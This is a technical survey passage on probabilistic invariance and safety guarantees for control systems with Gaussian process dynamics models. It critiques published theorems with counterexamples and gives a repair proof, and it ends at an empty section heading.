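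Trajectory sampling is used in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon and applies the first. In *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019), the controller plans with the GP's mean, and the sampled trajectories represent possible responses of the real system. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024) includes the samples in the planning problem. It assumes that the true dynamics have no process noise, so all the uncertainty is about f. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, this method's safety guarantee holds as the number of samples approaches infinity. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) derive a safety guarantee from finitely many sampled functions.

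Drawing approximate whole functions takes less computation. This method represents f as a weighted sum of finitely many basis functions, such as cosines with random frequencies, and draws the weights once per trajectory. A computer can then iterate the resulting explicit function for as long as needed, with computing time proportional to the number of steps. Hewing and colleagues obtained results almost indistinguishable from the ground truth with ten random basis functions for the squared exponential kernels and the exact basis function for the linear kernel. They expect complex applications to need hundreds or a few thousand basis functions.

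Their third method avoids sampling. It linearizes the GP's mean along the predicted mean trajectory and keeps the full matrix C, evaluated on that trajectory, instead of only its diagonal. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps, rather than linearly as it does under the independence assumption. The method worked almost perfectly for the two systems with an offset but made significant errors for the two with a gain. The kernels for the systems with a gain vanish at zero, so the predicted uncertainty added at each step shrinks as the mean trajectory approaches zero, even though individual trajectories may be far from zero.

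Ridderbusch and colleagues also use linearization. They approximate the GP near each successive mean state by a straight line with a random offset, and track the covariance between the offset and the state. On the equation dx/dt = x·cos(x), with a GP trained on nine data points, the method closely matched trajectories from 5,000 sampled functions, although it slightly underestimated the variance. It failed near the unstable equilibrium at zero, where some trajectories go left and others right, because a single Gaussian cannot represent two groups. The method covers only one state dimension, and Ridderbusch and colleagues leave open whether a similar one exists for discrete-time GPSSMs.

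Beckers and Hirche propose a compromise in which each prediction takes into account only the last m states. With m = 0 this is the independence assumption, and for the first m steps it is exact. They also prove that a shorter memory overestimates the uncertainty. This does not contradict Hewing and colleagues, because the two results concern different quantities. In the constant-offset system without process noise, one observed step reveals θ, so the following step is certain, and a model without memory overestimates its uncertainty. But before the trajectory starts, θ is unknown, and the range of places where the robot could end up is much wider than that model predicts. A safety guarantee made in advance has to account for this wider range.

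Training a separate GP for each number of steps ahead also avoids repeated prediction. Scampicchio and colleagues note that every prediction is then exactly Gaussian. However, a model that predicts 20 steps ahead must take 20 successive inputs as arguments, so it is harder to learn and needs more data.

### Stability and reachability results that use the assumption

Several published guarantees for GP dynamics rely on independence. Some of them lose their meaning without it, while others need only a small repair.

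Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Dynamics*, treat the full GP as a Markov chain. For a finite horizon, they compute the starting states from which the robot has at least a chosen probability of ending in a target region. For an infinite horizon, they prove that with a stationary kernel and a prior mean of zero, the distribution of the state converges to the same limit from every starting point. The proof relies on the GP predicting a next state near zero when the current state is far from the data, which pulls distant states back. This behavior comes from the prior, and a real robot may not share it.

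Redrawing the error at every step also affects the state's long-run behavior. In one of their examples, the GP's mean has two attractors, and the starting point determines where the state settles. But the full GP model has a single limiting distribution, because new errors eventually move the state from one attractor to the other. Under one fixed function without process noise, the state could stay near one attractor forever.

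Their analysis of the GP's mean does not rely on the assumption. It finds a ball around the target in which each step multiplies the distance to the target by at most a factor γ < 1. If the ball has radius ρ, the state stays inside under any disturbance of size at most (1 − γ)ρ per step. This worst-case result holds even if the disturbance has the same size and direction at every step, so it also holds for a persistent model error, provided that a separate argument bounds the error's size.

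The bound by Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, is easy to repair. They build a tube around a predicted trajectory. Let e(t) be the distance between the actual and the predicted state, and K(t) the radius of the tube. Let s(t) be the probability that, from at least one point of the tube at time t, the function leads outside the tube at time t+1. Their theorem states that

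Pr(e(t+1) > K(t+1)) ≤ s(t)·Pr(e(t) ≤ K(t)) + Pr(e(t) > K(t))

The product is justified only if the function is independent of the current state. But the state can be outside the tube at time t+1 only if it was already outside at time t or if the function leads out from some point of the tube. The probability of being outside is therefore at most s(t) + Pr(e(t) > K(t)), however the function and the state are correlated. Replacing the factor Pr(e(t) ≤ K(t)) by 1 weakens the guarantee only slightly, from 90% to at least 89.4%, regardless of the number of steps. In the paper's test on a simulated car that must climb a hill, 91.6% of 1,000 trajectories stayed within the 90% bounds.

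*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis for Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Griffioen and Arcak, 2023) describes its reachable sets as containing whole trajectories with an exact probability, a claim that is harder to repair. At each step, the method takes the squared distance between the next state and its prediction, measured in standard deviations. For a state with n coordinates, this has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n squared independent standard Gaussians. The method then adds the squared distances over T steps and assigns the sum a chi-squared distribution with nT degrees of freedom, which is correct if the terms are independent.

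A constant offset without process noise is the extreme counterexample. All T terms are then equal, and for one coordinate and 100 steps, the nominal 99% set contains the trajectory with only 76% probability.

Griffioen and Arcak's simulations are inconclusive. For a chaotic map over 100 steps, 98.2% of 1,000 trajectories lay in the 99% set. For a traffic model over 20 steps, all 1,000 did, which would have a chance of about 1 in 23,000 if the probability were exactly 99%. The theorem remains a good approximation when data have made the posterior variance negligible compared with the process noise, because the process noise really is independent from step to step.

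### When redrawing the error is nearly right

The main defence of assuming new noise at every step is that it makes analysis possible. Beckers and Hirche note that most control theory tools, including standard stability theory, require a Markov model. Exact prediction also needs a covariance matrix that grows with every step, which is a serious burden in a long simulation.

The assumption is also close to the truth in some conditions. Under a squared exponential kernel, a system that moves more than three length scales at each step encounters a practically new error each time. This is why a GP with a length scale of 0.1 behaves like the additive-noise system in Hewing and colleagues' simulations, where the noise alone typically moves the state by ten length scales per step. Model error may also be too small to matter. With a = 0.95, however, its variance has to be well below 1/39 of the noise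 variance, because at 1/39 a persistent offset contributes as much to the long-run variance as the noise does.

Safe control tends to violate the first condition. Ridderbusch and colleagues observe that successive states lie close together under stable dynamics, so the model's errors at those states are correlated. A controller that keeps a robot inside a small set also returns it repeatedly to the same states, where the model's errors are the same even if the length scale is short.

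The quadrotor models of Griffioen, Zhong and colleagues are even further from the favourable case, because the unknown part is almost exactly a constant offset. Whether their invariance theorem still holds under such correlation depends on how its proof gets from one step to the next.

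## What it means for a set to be invariant with a probability

The phrase "invariant with probability p" has at least four definitions in control theory. Over a long flight, the guarantees they provide range from near-certain safety to none, so an invariance theorem's value depends on which definition it uses.

### Four definitions

Consider the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), where the noise w(k) is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 and independent from step to step. Let S be the interval [−2, 2]. Each requirement below must hold for every starting state x(0) in S, and the last column gives the highest p for which it holds.

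| Notion | Requirement | Highest p in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Pr(x(1) ∈ S) ≥ p | 0.977 |
| Per-time | For each k ≥ 1, Pr(x(k) ∈ S) ≥ p | 0.977 |
| N-step | Pr(x(k) ∈ S for all k ≤ N) ≥ p | 0.93 for N = 100, 0.58 for N = 1,000 |
| Infinite-horizon | Pr(x(k) ∈ S for all k) ≥ p | 0 |

The worst starting points are the edges of S. From x = 2, the next state has mean 1, so the boundary is two standard deviations away and the state stays inside with probability 0.977. After that, the mean keeps halving while the variance grows only to 1/3, so the probability of being inside at a given time rises to 0.9995 in the long run. But the probability of having stayed inside at every step so far can only fall, by about 1 part in 2,000 per step once the starting point no longer has much effect.

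If a state leaves S at step 10 and returns at step 11, step 11 counts as a success under the per-time notion, but the whole trajectory counts as a failure under the trajectory-level (N-step) notion.

The one-step and per-time probabilities are equal here only because the system pulls the state back. If leaving S instead wrecked the robot, so that it stayed where it was, the one-step probability would still be 0.977, since it concerns only starts inside S. But the per-time probability at step k would equal the k-step probability and fall towards zero as k grows.

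Gao and colleagues trace the one-step notion to work on predictive control. One group first defined the per-time notion for linear systems in discrete time, and Kofman, De Doná and colleagues extended it to continuous time in *Computation of Continuous-Time Probabilistic Invariant Sets and Ultimate Bounds*. Gao and colleagues define the two trajectory-level notions for systems whose controller has not yet been chosen. A set qualifies if, for each starting state, some controller within the input limits achieves probability p.

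Griffioen and colleagues build on the per-time notion. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, they write that the trajectory stays in the set "for all time with a particular probability". This is easy to misread as a guarantee over the whole infinite horizon, which is impossible with Gaussian noise.

### Why Gaussian noise rules out safety forever

Let S be any bounded set, and pick a coordinate in which the noise has positive variance. In that coordinate, S fits into an interval of some length 2R. Given the current state and input, the next value of the coordinate is Gaussian, and an interval of fixed length captures the most probability when the mean is at its centre. The next state is therefore outside S with probability at least

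η = Pr(|w| > R) > 0

The noise is independent from step to step, so the probability of staying in S for N steps is at most (1 − η)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows.

The proof uses no properties of f or the controller. It holds for every function a GP allows, so it also holds when the model error is one fixed function. In the example, η is about 0.00006, and the actual exit rate is about eight times higher.

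How much this matters depends on the time scale. In the example, the probability of staying inside falls to one half after about 1,350 steps, a little over two minutes at ten updates per second. Gao and colleagues model a heated room that a controller adjusts once a minute. The new temperature is 0.9 times the old one plus 1.5 °C, plus up to 2 °C of heating or cooling, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The best controller keeps a room that starts anywhere between 23 and 28 °C in that range for 50 minutes with a probability above 0.98. Most of the risk comes from starting at the edge, because bringing the room back to the middle takes a few minutes. Once the room is there, if the controller aims for 25.5 °C, the chance of leaving the range is about 6 in 10 million per minute, or roughly one exit every three years.

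### Computing the N-step probability

The N-step probability has an exact recursion that runs backwards in time. Let t(y | x, u) be the probability density of the next state y, and let Vₖ(x) be the highest probability of staying in S from step k to step N. At the last step V_N(x) = 1 for every x in S. Before that,

Vₖ(x) = max over u in U of ∫ Vₖ₊₁(y) t(y | x, u) dy

where the integral covers only S, so trajectories that leave count as zero. V₀(x) is the N-step probability from x, and the maximizing inputs form the controller.

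The set S is N-step invariant with probability p if V₀(x) ≥ p for every state x in S. If V₀ is below p at some states, Gao and colleagues discard those states and run the recursion again. They have to repeat it because a smaller set is easier to leave, so discarding some states lowers V₀ at the others. With finitely many states and inputs, the procedure stops at the largest subset of S that meets the condition. In a two-dimensional example with N = 5 and p = 0.8, it took eight rounds.

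Continuous states require a grid, which causes two difficulties. The first is the size of the table of transition probabilities. With cells 0.5 units wide, the allowed region of the planar quadrotor has 313,600 cells, so the table has almost 100 billion entries for each input. Halving the cell width makes the table 256 times as large.

The other difficulty is the error from the grid. Gao and colleagues bound it by 4·vol(S)·L·N·δ, where δ is the cell width and L limits how fast the density t can change. The bound grows with N, so it gives no guarantee over an infinite horizon. In their two-dimensional example, they ignore the error because they consider L small. But their noise has a standard deviation of 1/30 in each coordinate, so L must be at least 2,600. The bound then exceeds 1 for any cell width above about 0.00002, so it does not prove that the computed sets are accurate, though they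 may well be.

The recursion also requires a Markov model, which for a GPSSM means the independence assumption.

### Bounded noise: certain safety somewhere, or none anywhere

Safety forever is impossible under the Gaussian model, which allows arbitrarily strong gusts, but real gusts have limited strength. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows that, when the noise is bounded, some state in the safe set X is safe forever with positive probability if and only if X contains a nonempty robust invariant set. The result assumes that X is closed and bounded and that the next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance. It also assumes that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution on a closed, bounded set D, and that every neighbourhood of every point of D has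 positive probability.

One direction is immediate, since a trajectory that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. The proof of the other direction has four steps:

1. Let V(x) be the probability of staying in X forever from x. Wu, Ong and Xue show that V is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its values near a point cannot be much higher than its value at the point. It therefore attains a maximum m on X, and by assumption m > 0.
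2. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, with exits counted as zero. At a state where V = m, this average equals m although no value exceeds m. The next state therefore also has V = m, with probability 1.
3. A trajectory from such a state stays among the states with V = m forever, with probability 1. These states all lie in X, so m = 1.
4. If some disturbance in D led out of this group of states, all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, by continuity. Together they have positive probability, which contradicts step 2. The group is therefore robust invariant.

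Step 3 implies that the highest probability of staying in X forever, over all starting states, is either 1 or 0, although individual states can have probabilities in between.

Which of the two it is can depend on the exact bound on the noise, which no data set would reveal. Suppose the noise in the scalar example is bounded by w̄. A long series of maximal pushes then drives the state towards 2w̄. With w̄ = 1, the interval [−2, 2] is robust invariant, and every state in it is safe forever. With w̄ = 1.01, every trajectory eventually leaves, even though an exit from x = 0 takes at least seven nearly maximal pushes in the same direction. Flight records could hardly distinguish the two bounds, so an infinite-horizon guarantee is mainly a statement about the assumed limit on the noise.

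Gao and colleagues had found earlier that an infinite-horizon invariant set with p > 0 must contain a robust controlled invariant set. Their proof uses the states with the highest probability of staying forever, but such states may not exist if the set is not closed. For example, a set could consist of states numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, at positions 1 − 1/n. From state n, the system moves to state n+1 with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise leaves the set. The probability of staying forever is about 0.29 from state 1 and rises with n. Yet the set contains no robust invariant set, because the system can leave from any state. The set is not closed because it lacks its limit point at position 1. Wu, Ong and Xue exclude such cases by requiring X to be closed and bounded.

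In a method based on this equivalence, Wu, Ong and Xue first compute a robust invariant set, then use sampled disturbances to find states from which the system will probably reach that set within K steps without leaving X. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, the system is safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The bound does not decay after the system reaches the robust invariant set, because the exponent includes only the steps before that.

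In one example, X is the unit disc, and each step multiplies the distance r from the centre by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where d is random and lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, d = 1, the factor is 0.9 + r². The robust invariant set is therefore the disc r² ≤ 0.1, which covers a tenth of X's area. But d has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so values near 1 practically never occur. Using sampled disturbances, the method certified an average of 43% of X as safe forever with probability at least 0.8, and 74% with probability at least 0.5. Both results hold with 99.9% confidence over the draw of the samples.

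### From a per-time probability to a whole flight

A per-time guarantee limits the probability of being outside S at each step to 1 − p. Over T steps, the expected number of steps outside is therefore at most T(1 − p). The probability of at least one exit cannot exceed this number, so

Pr(x(k) ∈ S for all k ≤ T) ≥ 1 − T(1 − p)

This *union bound* holds however the steps are related, but it guarantees nothing once T reaches 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.99, that is 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten updates per second.

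If the system is Markov, per-time invariance gives a better bound than the union bound. With k = 1, each state in S has a probability of at least p of staying in S for one more step, so the probability of staying for T steps is at least pᵀ. For p = 0.99 and T = 100, this is 0.37, while the union bound gives 0. With a persistent model error the system is not Markov, so only the union bound applies.

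The true trajectory-level probability may be far higher than either bound. Suppose 99% of the functions drawn from a GP keep the state inside forever, and the other 1% keep it outside from the first step on. The per-time and trajectory-level probabilities are then both 0.99 for any T. Over 100 steps, the expected time outside is one step, the same as if each step independently had a 1% chance of being outside. But here that average comes from a 1% chance of spending all 100 steps outside.

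Much of the loss comes from using a single p for all steps. In the scalar example p = 0.977, so the union bound gives no guarantee after 44 steps. But when the state starts at the edge of the set, the probability of being outside is 0.023 only at the first step, and soon drops to 0.0005. Using the actual probabilities in the union bound over 100 steps gives 0.92, close to the true value of 0.93.

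The alternative is to raise p. To stay inside for a ten-minute flight of 6,000 steps with probability 0.95, the union bound requires p = 0.999992. For a Gaussian state with four coordinates, the ellipsoid that contains this much probability extends 5.4 standard deviations along each axis. Under the multivariate Chebyshev inequality, it must extend 693 standard deviations. Raising p therefore cannot realistically extend a guarantee that relies on Chebyshev to a whole flight.

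### Stochastic barrier certificates

Another approach bounds the risk of ever leaving without going through the per-time probabilities. A *stochastic barrier certificate* is a function v of the state that acts as a risk score. It must satisfy three conditions:

- v(x) ≥ 0 in X and at every state that the system can reach from X in one step;
- v(x) ≥ 1 at those of these states that lie outside X;
- from each x in X, the expected value of v at the next state is at most v(x).

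The probability of ever leaving X from x(0) is then at most v(x(0)). If each trajectory is frozen at the moment it leaves, the average of v over all trajectories never rises above its initial value v(x(0)). At any time, v is at least 1 on the trajectories that have left and at least 0 on the others, so the fraction that has left is at most v(x(0)). Probability theorists call a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value a *supermartingale*.

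The probability a certificate can guarantee depends heavily on where its conditions must hold. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, tested this on an oscillator with bounded noise, using semidefinite programming to search for polynomials v of degree 8. The certified probability of staying in the unit disc forever was 0.0000002 when they required the third condition on the whole plane, and 0.9465 when they required it only inside the disc. Both are valid lower bounds for the same system, and their simulations suggested a true value of 1. Because the oscillator meets the conditions of Wu, Ong and Xue's theorem, the larger bound also implies that the disc must contain a robust invariant set.

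If the noise is Gaussian and X is bounded, the state eventually leaves X with probability 1, so no certificate can give a useful infinite-horizon bound. Designers instead let the expected value of v rise by at most c per step, and the probability of leaving within N steps is then at most v(x(0)) + cN.

For the scalar example, the simplest choice is v(x) = x²/4. The expected next value is v(x)/4 + 1/16, so c = 1/16, and the bound guarantees nothing after 16 steps, even from x = 0. The function v(x) = exp(1.25(x² − 4)) rises much more steeply near the boundary and reduces c to 0.0043. With this function, the bound guarantees that a state starting at x = 0 stays inside for 100 steps with probability at least 0.56, while the true probability is 0.95.

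For a GPSSM, computing the expectation from the same posterior at every step again relies on the independence assumption. A certificate that works for every plausible function f avoids this assumption, but requires a bound on f that holds at all points at once.

### When a per-time guarantee is enough

The per-time notion has the advantages of allowing unbounded noise and having no time limit. It is also easy to compute, because the mean and covariance of the state at each time are enough. Designers can also obtain per-time sets from robust invariant ones.

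For linear systems, Kofman and colleagues give explicit formulas. If s is the long-run standard deviation of a one-dimensional system in continuous time, the interval [−b, b] is per-time invariant with probability p for starts within [−γb, γb], where

b = s/√((1 − γ²)(1 − p))

For p = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the interval extends 23 standard deviations to each side, or 5.9 if the noise is Gaussian. If two sets are invariant with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their intersection is invariant with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, and their union is invariant with probability at least the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

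The factor γ < 1 is necessary in continuous time. Over a very short interval, random noise moves the state much further than the controller does. A state that starts exactly on the boundary is therefore outside the set a moment later with probability near one half, however large the set is. A fast digital controller has nearly the same problem. If the scalar example ran with steps 100 times shorter and the same long-run variance, its per-time probability for [−2, 2] would drop from 0.977 to 0.58.

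The main objection is that a single exit from the set may be a crash. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that under unbounded noise, risk accumulates over time even when each step is safe with high probability. The fraction of time spent outside the range is the right measure for a room that is slightly too cold for a few minutes a month, but it is misleading for a quadrotor near a wall, because the calculation lets a trajectory pass through the wall and counts it as safe again when it comes back.

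Wang and colleagues propose to control the long-term probability of safety directly. They compute in advance, for each state, the probability of remaining safe over a chosen period. During operation, the controller plans only for the immediate future, choosing inputs that keep this probability from falling below a threshold. They also call their technique "probabilistic invariance", although it keeps a probability within limits rather than the state. For systems whose equations are linear in the input u, the condition is a linear constraint on u, so enforcing it takes little computation. The advance computation is much more demanding, and it grows with dimension as it does for the grid.

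An easier remedy is to keep S well away from the wall, so that the robot can leave S without immediately crashing. In the scalar example, moving the wall from 2 to 3 lowers the long-run probability of being beyond it at a given time from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 5 million. But these figures assume a Gaussian distribution. With the same variance and no assumption about the distribution's shape, Chebyshev's inequality lowers the upper bound on this probability only from 8.3% to 3.7%.

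## Deriving probabilistic invariance from robust invariance

A designer can obtain a per-time guarantee by replacing the random disturbance with one bounded to a *confidence region* of level p, a set that contains the random disturbance with probability at least p. Under certain conditions, a set that is robust invariant for the bounded system is per-time invariant with probability p for the original system.

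In the earlier example x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the noise satisfies |w| ≤ 1 with probability 0.954. The interval [−2, 2] is robust invariant for this range, so the correspondence gives a per-time probability of at least 0.954. The true value is 0.977.

The equivalence that Wu and colleagues proved for safety over an infinite horizon uses the full range of a bounded disturbance. Here the region only has to contain most of the probability, so the noise can be unbounded.

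### From linear systems to Gaussian process models

In *On a Correspondence between Probabilistic and Robust Invariant Sets for Linear Systems*, Hewing, Carron and colleagues (2018) established the correspondence for linear systems. They derived a condition on the confidence region and showed that the common choices, boxes and ellipsoids, satisfy it. In *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints*, Wang, Hoang and Gros (2024) note that earlier methods required zero-mean disturbances and a diagonalizable or invertible system matrix. Their proof requires neither, but it still assumes that the disturbances are independent and have known mean and covariance.

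Some versions of the theorem omit part of these assumptions. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) states it for zero-mean disturbances with known covariance. The 2023 paper by Griffioen and colleagues, which first applied the correspondence to GPSSMs, requires only that the region D contain the disturbance with probability at least p.

That is not enough, as a counterexample shows. Let x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(k), where d(k) is 0 with probability 0.95 and otherwise +100 or −100 with equal probability, independently at each step. The range |d| ≤ 1 contains the disturbance with probability 0.95, and [−2, 2] is robust invariant for this range. But a single shock of 100 keeps the state outside for six steps, at 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. In the long run, the state is inside only if there was no shock in the last six steps, which has probability of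 about 0.95⁶, or 74%.

A region based on the covariance avoids this problem. The shocks give d a variance of 500, so Chebyshev's inequality gives the range |d| ≤ √(500/0.05) = 100, which includes the shocks. Griffioen and colleagues (2024) construct their region this way and prove the correspondence from scratch.

### Why a one-step argument gives only pᵏ

A simpler proof would consider one step at a time. The disturbance lies in the region with probability p, and robust invariance then keeps the state in the set. But the same reasoning applies to the next step only if the state is still in the set, so for independent disturbances the bound falls to pᵏ after k steps. With p = 0.95, the bound is about 0.6% after 100 steps.

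For a task of known length, the designer can compensate by raising p. In *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing*, Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2025) plan a landing in N steps and want the vehicle to end in its target set with probability λ, so they choose p = λ^(1/N), which is 0.9995 for λ = 0.95 and N = 100. They treat the disturbances as independent, although errors in the measured state link successive steps. This is safe for zero-mean Gaussian disturbances if the regions are convex and symmetric about zero, because by the Gaussian correlation inequality, correlation then cannot lower the joint probability below pᴺ.

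However, no p below 1 gives a useful bound for all k. The one-step argument leaves out trajectories that leave the set and return. Including them requires tracking the whole distribution of the state.

### The 2024 theorem and its proof

Griffioen and colleagues consider a system that, with the controller u = Lx in place, has the form

x(k+1) = Āx(k) + d(k) + v(k), where Ā = A + BL

The term d(k) is unknown but always lies in a bounded set D. The term v(k) is random, and the theorem assumes that, given the current state, it has zero mean and covariance at most Σᵥ. For a GPSSM, d is the correction μ̂, whose squared length is at most φ, and v is the sum of the model error ḡ and the process noise w, so Σᵥ = K̄ + Q.

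The bounded substitute for v ranges over the ellipsoid V = E(0, nΣᵥ/(1−p)), where n is the number of state coordinates. The theorem states that if Āx + d + v lies in Z for every x in Z, d in D and v in V, then Z is per-time invariant with probability p. The proof has four steps:

1. Follow the mean m(k) and covariance P(k) of the state from a known start x(0) in Z, where P(0) = 0. The new mean is Ām(k) plus some vector in D. The new covariance P(k+1) is at most ĀP(k)Āᵀ + Σᵥ.
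2. By the multivariate Chebyshev inequality, the ellipsoid Eₖ = E(m(k), nP(k)/(1−p)) contains x(k) with probability at least p.
3. Show that each point of Eₖ₊₁ has the form Āx + d + v, with x in Eₖ, d in D and v in V.
4. The ellipsoid E₀ is the single point x(0), which lies in Z. If Eₖ lies in Z, then by step 3 and robust invariance so does Eₖ₊₁. The set Z therefore contains Eₖ at every time, and with it at least probability p.

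Step 3 relies on a property of ellipsoids. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, and for any shape matrices S₁ and S₂, the ellipsoid E(0, S₁ + S₂) lies inside the Minkowski sum of E(0, S₁) and E(0, S₂). In one dimension, this says that √(s₁ + s₂) is at most √s₁ + √s₂. Fiacchini and Alamo (2021), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, give a short general proof. Split a point x of E(0, S₁ + S₂) into

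x₁ = S₁(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹x and x₂ = S₂(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹x

The two parts add up to x. The first lies in E(0, S₁) because

x₁ᵀS₁⁻¹x₁ = xᵀ(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹S₁(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹x ≤ xᵀ(S₁ + S₂)⁻¹x ≤ 1

and the same calculation places x₂ in E(0, S₂).

The factor in V depends on n, the dimension of the state, even though ḡ and w together have 2n entries, because the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to the state rather than to the disturbance. V is the ellipsoid that makes the induction hold.

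### Chebyshev's factor against the chi-squared quantile

For n = 4 and p = 0.95, Chebyshev's factor n/(1−p) is 80. If the state were Gaussian, its squared distance from the mean would have a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the factor would be the 95% quantile, 9.5. Chebyshev's ellipsoid is therefore 2.9 times as wide as the Gaussian one. A Gaussian state would lie outside Chebyshev's ellipsoid with a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁶, instead of the permitted 1 in 20.

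One theorem in the 2023 paper uses the chi-squared quantile for the model error, which is Gaussian at any fixed point. Another uses Chebyshev's factor throughout, which gives a larger ellipsoid but a simpler computation. The matrix inequality no longer contains p, so solving it once gives the sets for all probability levels.

The 2024 proof cannot use the smaller factor because it requires a confidence region for the state, and the state is generally not Gaussian after the first step. In a linear system with zero-mean Gaussian disturbances, the random part of the state remains Gaussian. Fiacchini and Alamo prove that the chi-squared quantile is then sufficient, even if the disturbances are correlated over time.

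Chebyshev's looser factor can require a larger disturbance set than the one-step argument does. Suppose the disturbance has four coordinates and is independent Gaussian noise of known covariance. To keep the state inside for all of 100 steps with probability 0.95, the one-step argument needs p = 0.9995, for which the chi-squared quantile is 20. Chebyshev's factor is 80, which makes the disturbance set twice as wide, and it guarantees a probability of 0.95 only at each time separately, although with no time limit.

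### The bounded term is random

In step 1, the proof treats the term d as a non-random vector, so adding it to the random state shifts the distribution without changing the covariance.

In a GPSSM, however, d(k) is the correction μ̂ at the current state, so it varies randomly with the state. Suppose a scalar system has Ā = 0.95 and the correction rises by 0.04 per unit of x over the region where the state moves. The state then behaves as if Ā were 0.99, and independent noise produces a long-run variance almost five times what the recursion predicts. The bound φ does not prevent this, because it limits the size of the correction but not its slope.

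This gap hardly matters for the quadrotor models. Their corrections are almost constant, and therefore almost non-random, so the step is nearly correct for them.

### One fixed function need not have mean zero

The theorem also assumes that v(k) has mean zero given the current state. The model error ḡ has mean zero at a point chosen in advance, but x(k) results from earlier steps under the same unknown function, so it contains information about that function's errors. The 2024 paper emphasizes that the uncertainty in a GPSSM is not independent and identically distributed, and its theorem allows the variance to depend on the state. But the zero-mean assumption reintroduces the Markov property that Scampicchio and colleagues identify in recursive one-step predictions.

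The constant-offset system of Hewing and colleagues, x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ + w(k), violates this assumption. With θ and w of variance 1, the long-run variance of x is the 410 found earlier and its covariance with θ is 20, so the expected offset given the current state is

20x/410 = 0.049x

A state of 40 implies an average offset of 1.95. The controller pulls this state back by 0.05·40 = 2 per step, so on average the error cancels nearly all of the pull.

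The recursion in step 1 omits this effect and gives a variance of only 20.5, the value for a redrawn offset. For p = 0.95, the ellipsoid in step 2 is then the interval ±20.3. The true standard deviation is also 20.3, so this interval contains the state with a probability of 68% instead of at least 95%, and the proof fails for this system.

The conclusion is still true. The bounded disturbance in the theorem ranges over ±√(2/0.05) = ±6.32, and the smallest robust invariant interval is ±6.32/0.05 = ±126. This extends more than six true standard deviations to each side. The probability of leaving is highest on the first step from the edge, at about 4 in a million.

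The interval is large enough because robust invariance allows for a disturbance that acts at full strength in the same direction at every step. For independent noise, this makes the interval √39 times as wide as the one from the recursion, which is wider than necessary. The extra width is appropriate for a constant offset because persistence can raise the long-run variance by at most a factor of 39, and therefore the standard deviation by at most √39. This suggests a proof that does not use the covariance recursion.

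### A repair that allows any correlation

The following proof comes from none of the papers above. It measures distance in the S⁻¹-norm, ‖x‖ = √(xᵀS⁻¹x), so that the state is in the ellipsoid E(0, S) exactly when ‖x‖ ≤ 1. It requires three numbers:

- η < 1, such that ‖Āx‖ ≤ √η·‖x‖ for every x;
- b, the largest possible value of ‖d(k)‖;
- c², a bound on the mean of ‖v(k)‖² at every step.

The sum √η + b must be less than 1. Neither a zero mean nor a non-random d is necessary.

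Write s for √η and Gₖ for the sum 1 + s + … + sᵏ⁻¹, which equals (1 − sᵏ)/(1 − s). From a start with ‖x(0)‖ ≤ 1, applying the triangle inequality at every step gives

‖x(k)‖ ≤ sᵏ + bGₖ + Rₖ

where Rₖ = ‖v(k−1)‖ + s‖v(k−2)‖ + … + sᵏ⁻¹‖v(0)‖ is the only random part. The state can be outside the ellipsoid only if Rₖ exceeds 1 − sᵏ − bGₖ. Since 1 − sᵏ = (1 − s)Gₖ, this threshold equals (1 − s − b)Gₖ.

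Minkowski's inequality says that the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, however the terms are correlated. The root mean square of Rₖ is therefore at most cGₖ. By Chebyshev's inequality, a nonnegative quantity whose root mean square is at most cGₖ exceeds the threshold with probability at most (cGₖ)²/((1 − s − b)Gₖ)². The factor Gₖ cancels, which leaves

Pr(x(k) outside E(0, S)) ≤ c²/(1 − √η − b)²

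at every step k ≥ 1.

For the constant-offset system, S = 126.5², √η = 0.95, b = 0 and c² = 2/126.5². The bound is exactly 0.05, so the theorem's interval is valid with p = 0.95. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions about the distribution. Suppose the disturbance is the same at every step and equals 0 with probability 0.95, and +6.33 or −6.33 with probability 0.025 each. Its variance is 2, up to rounding. With probability 0.05 the disturbance is nonzero, and the state then eventually leaves the interval and never returns. For Gaussian disturbances, an interval of about ±47 would be enough.

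A published result for linear systems leads to the same formula. *Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (2022) considers a bounded disturbance of size at most δ and a random one with mean square τ². It measures risk by the average outcome in the worst fraction ε of cases. With the matrices in front of the disturbances omitted, it shows that a ball is invariant in this sense if its radius is at least

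(δ + τ/√ε)/(1 − ‖A‖)

For a ball of radius r, the repair has b = δ/r and c = τ/r. Setting its exit probability to ε and solving for r gives the same expression.

### Changing a 2 to a 4

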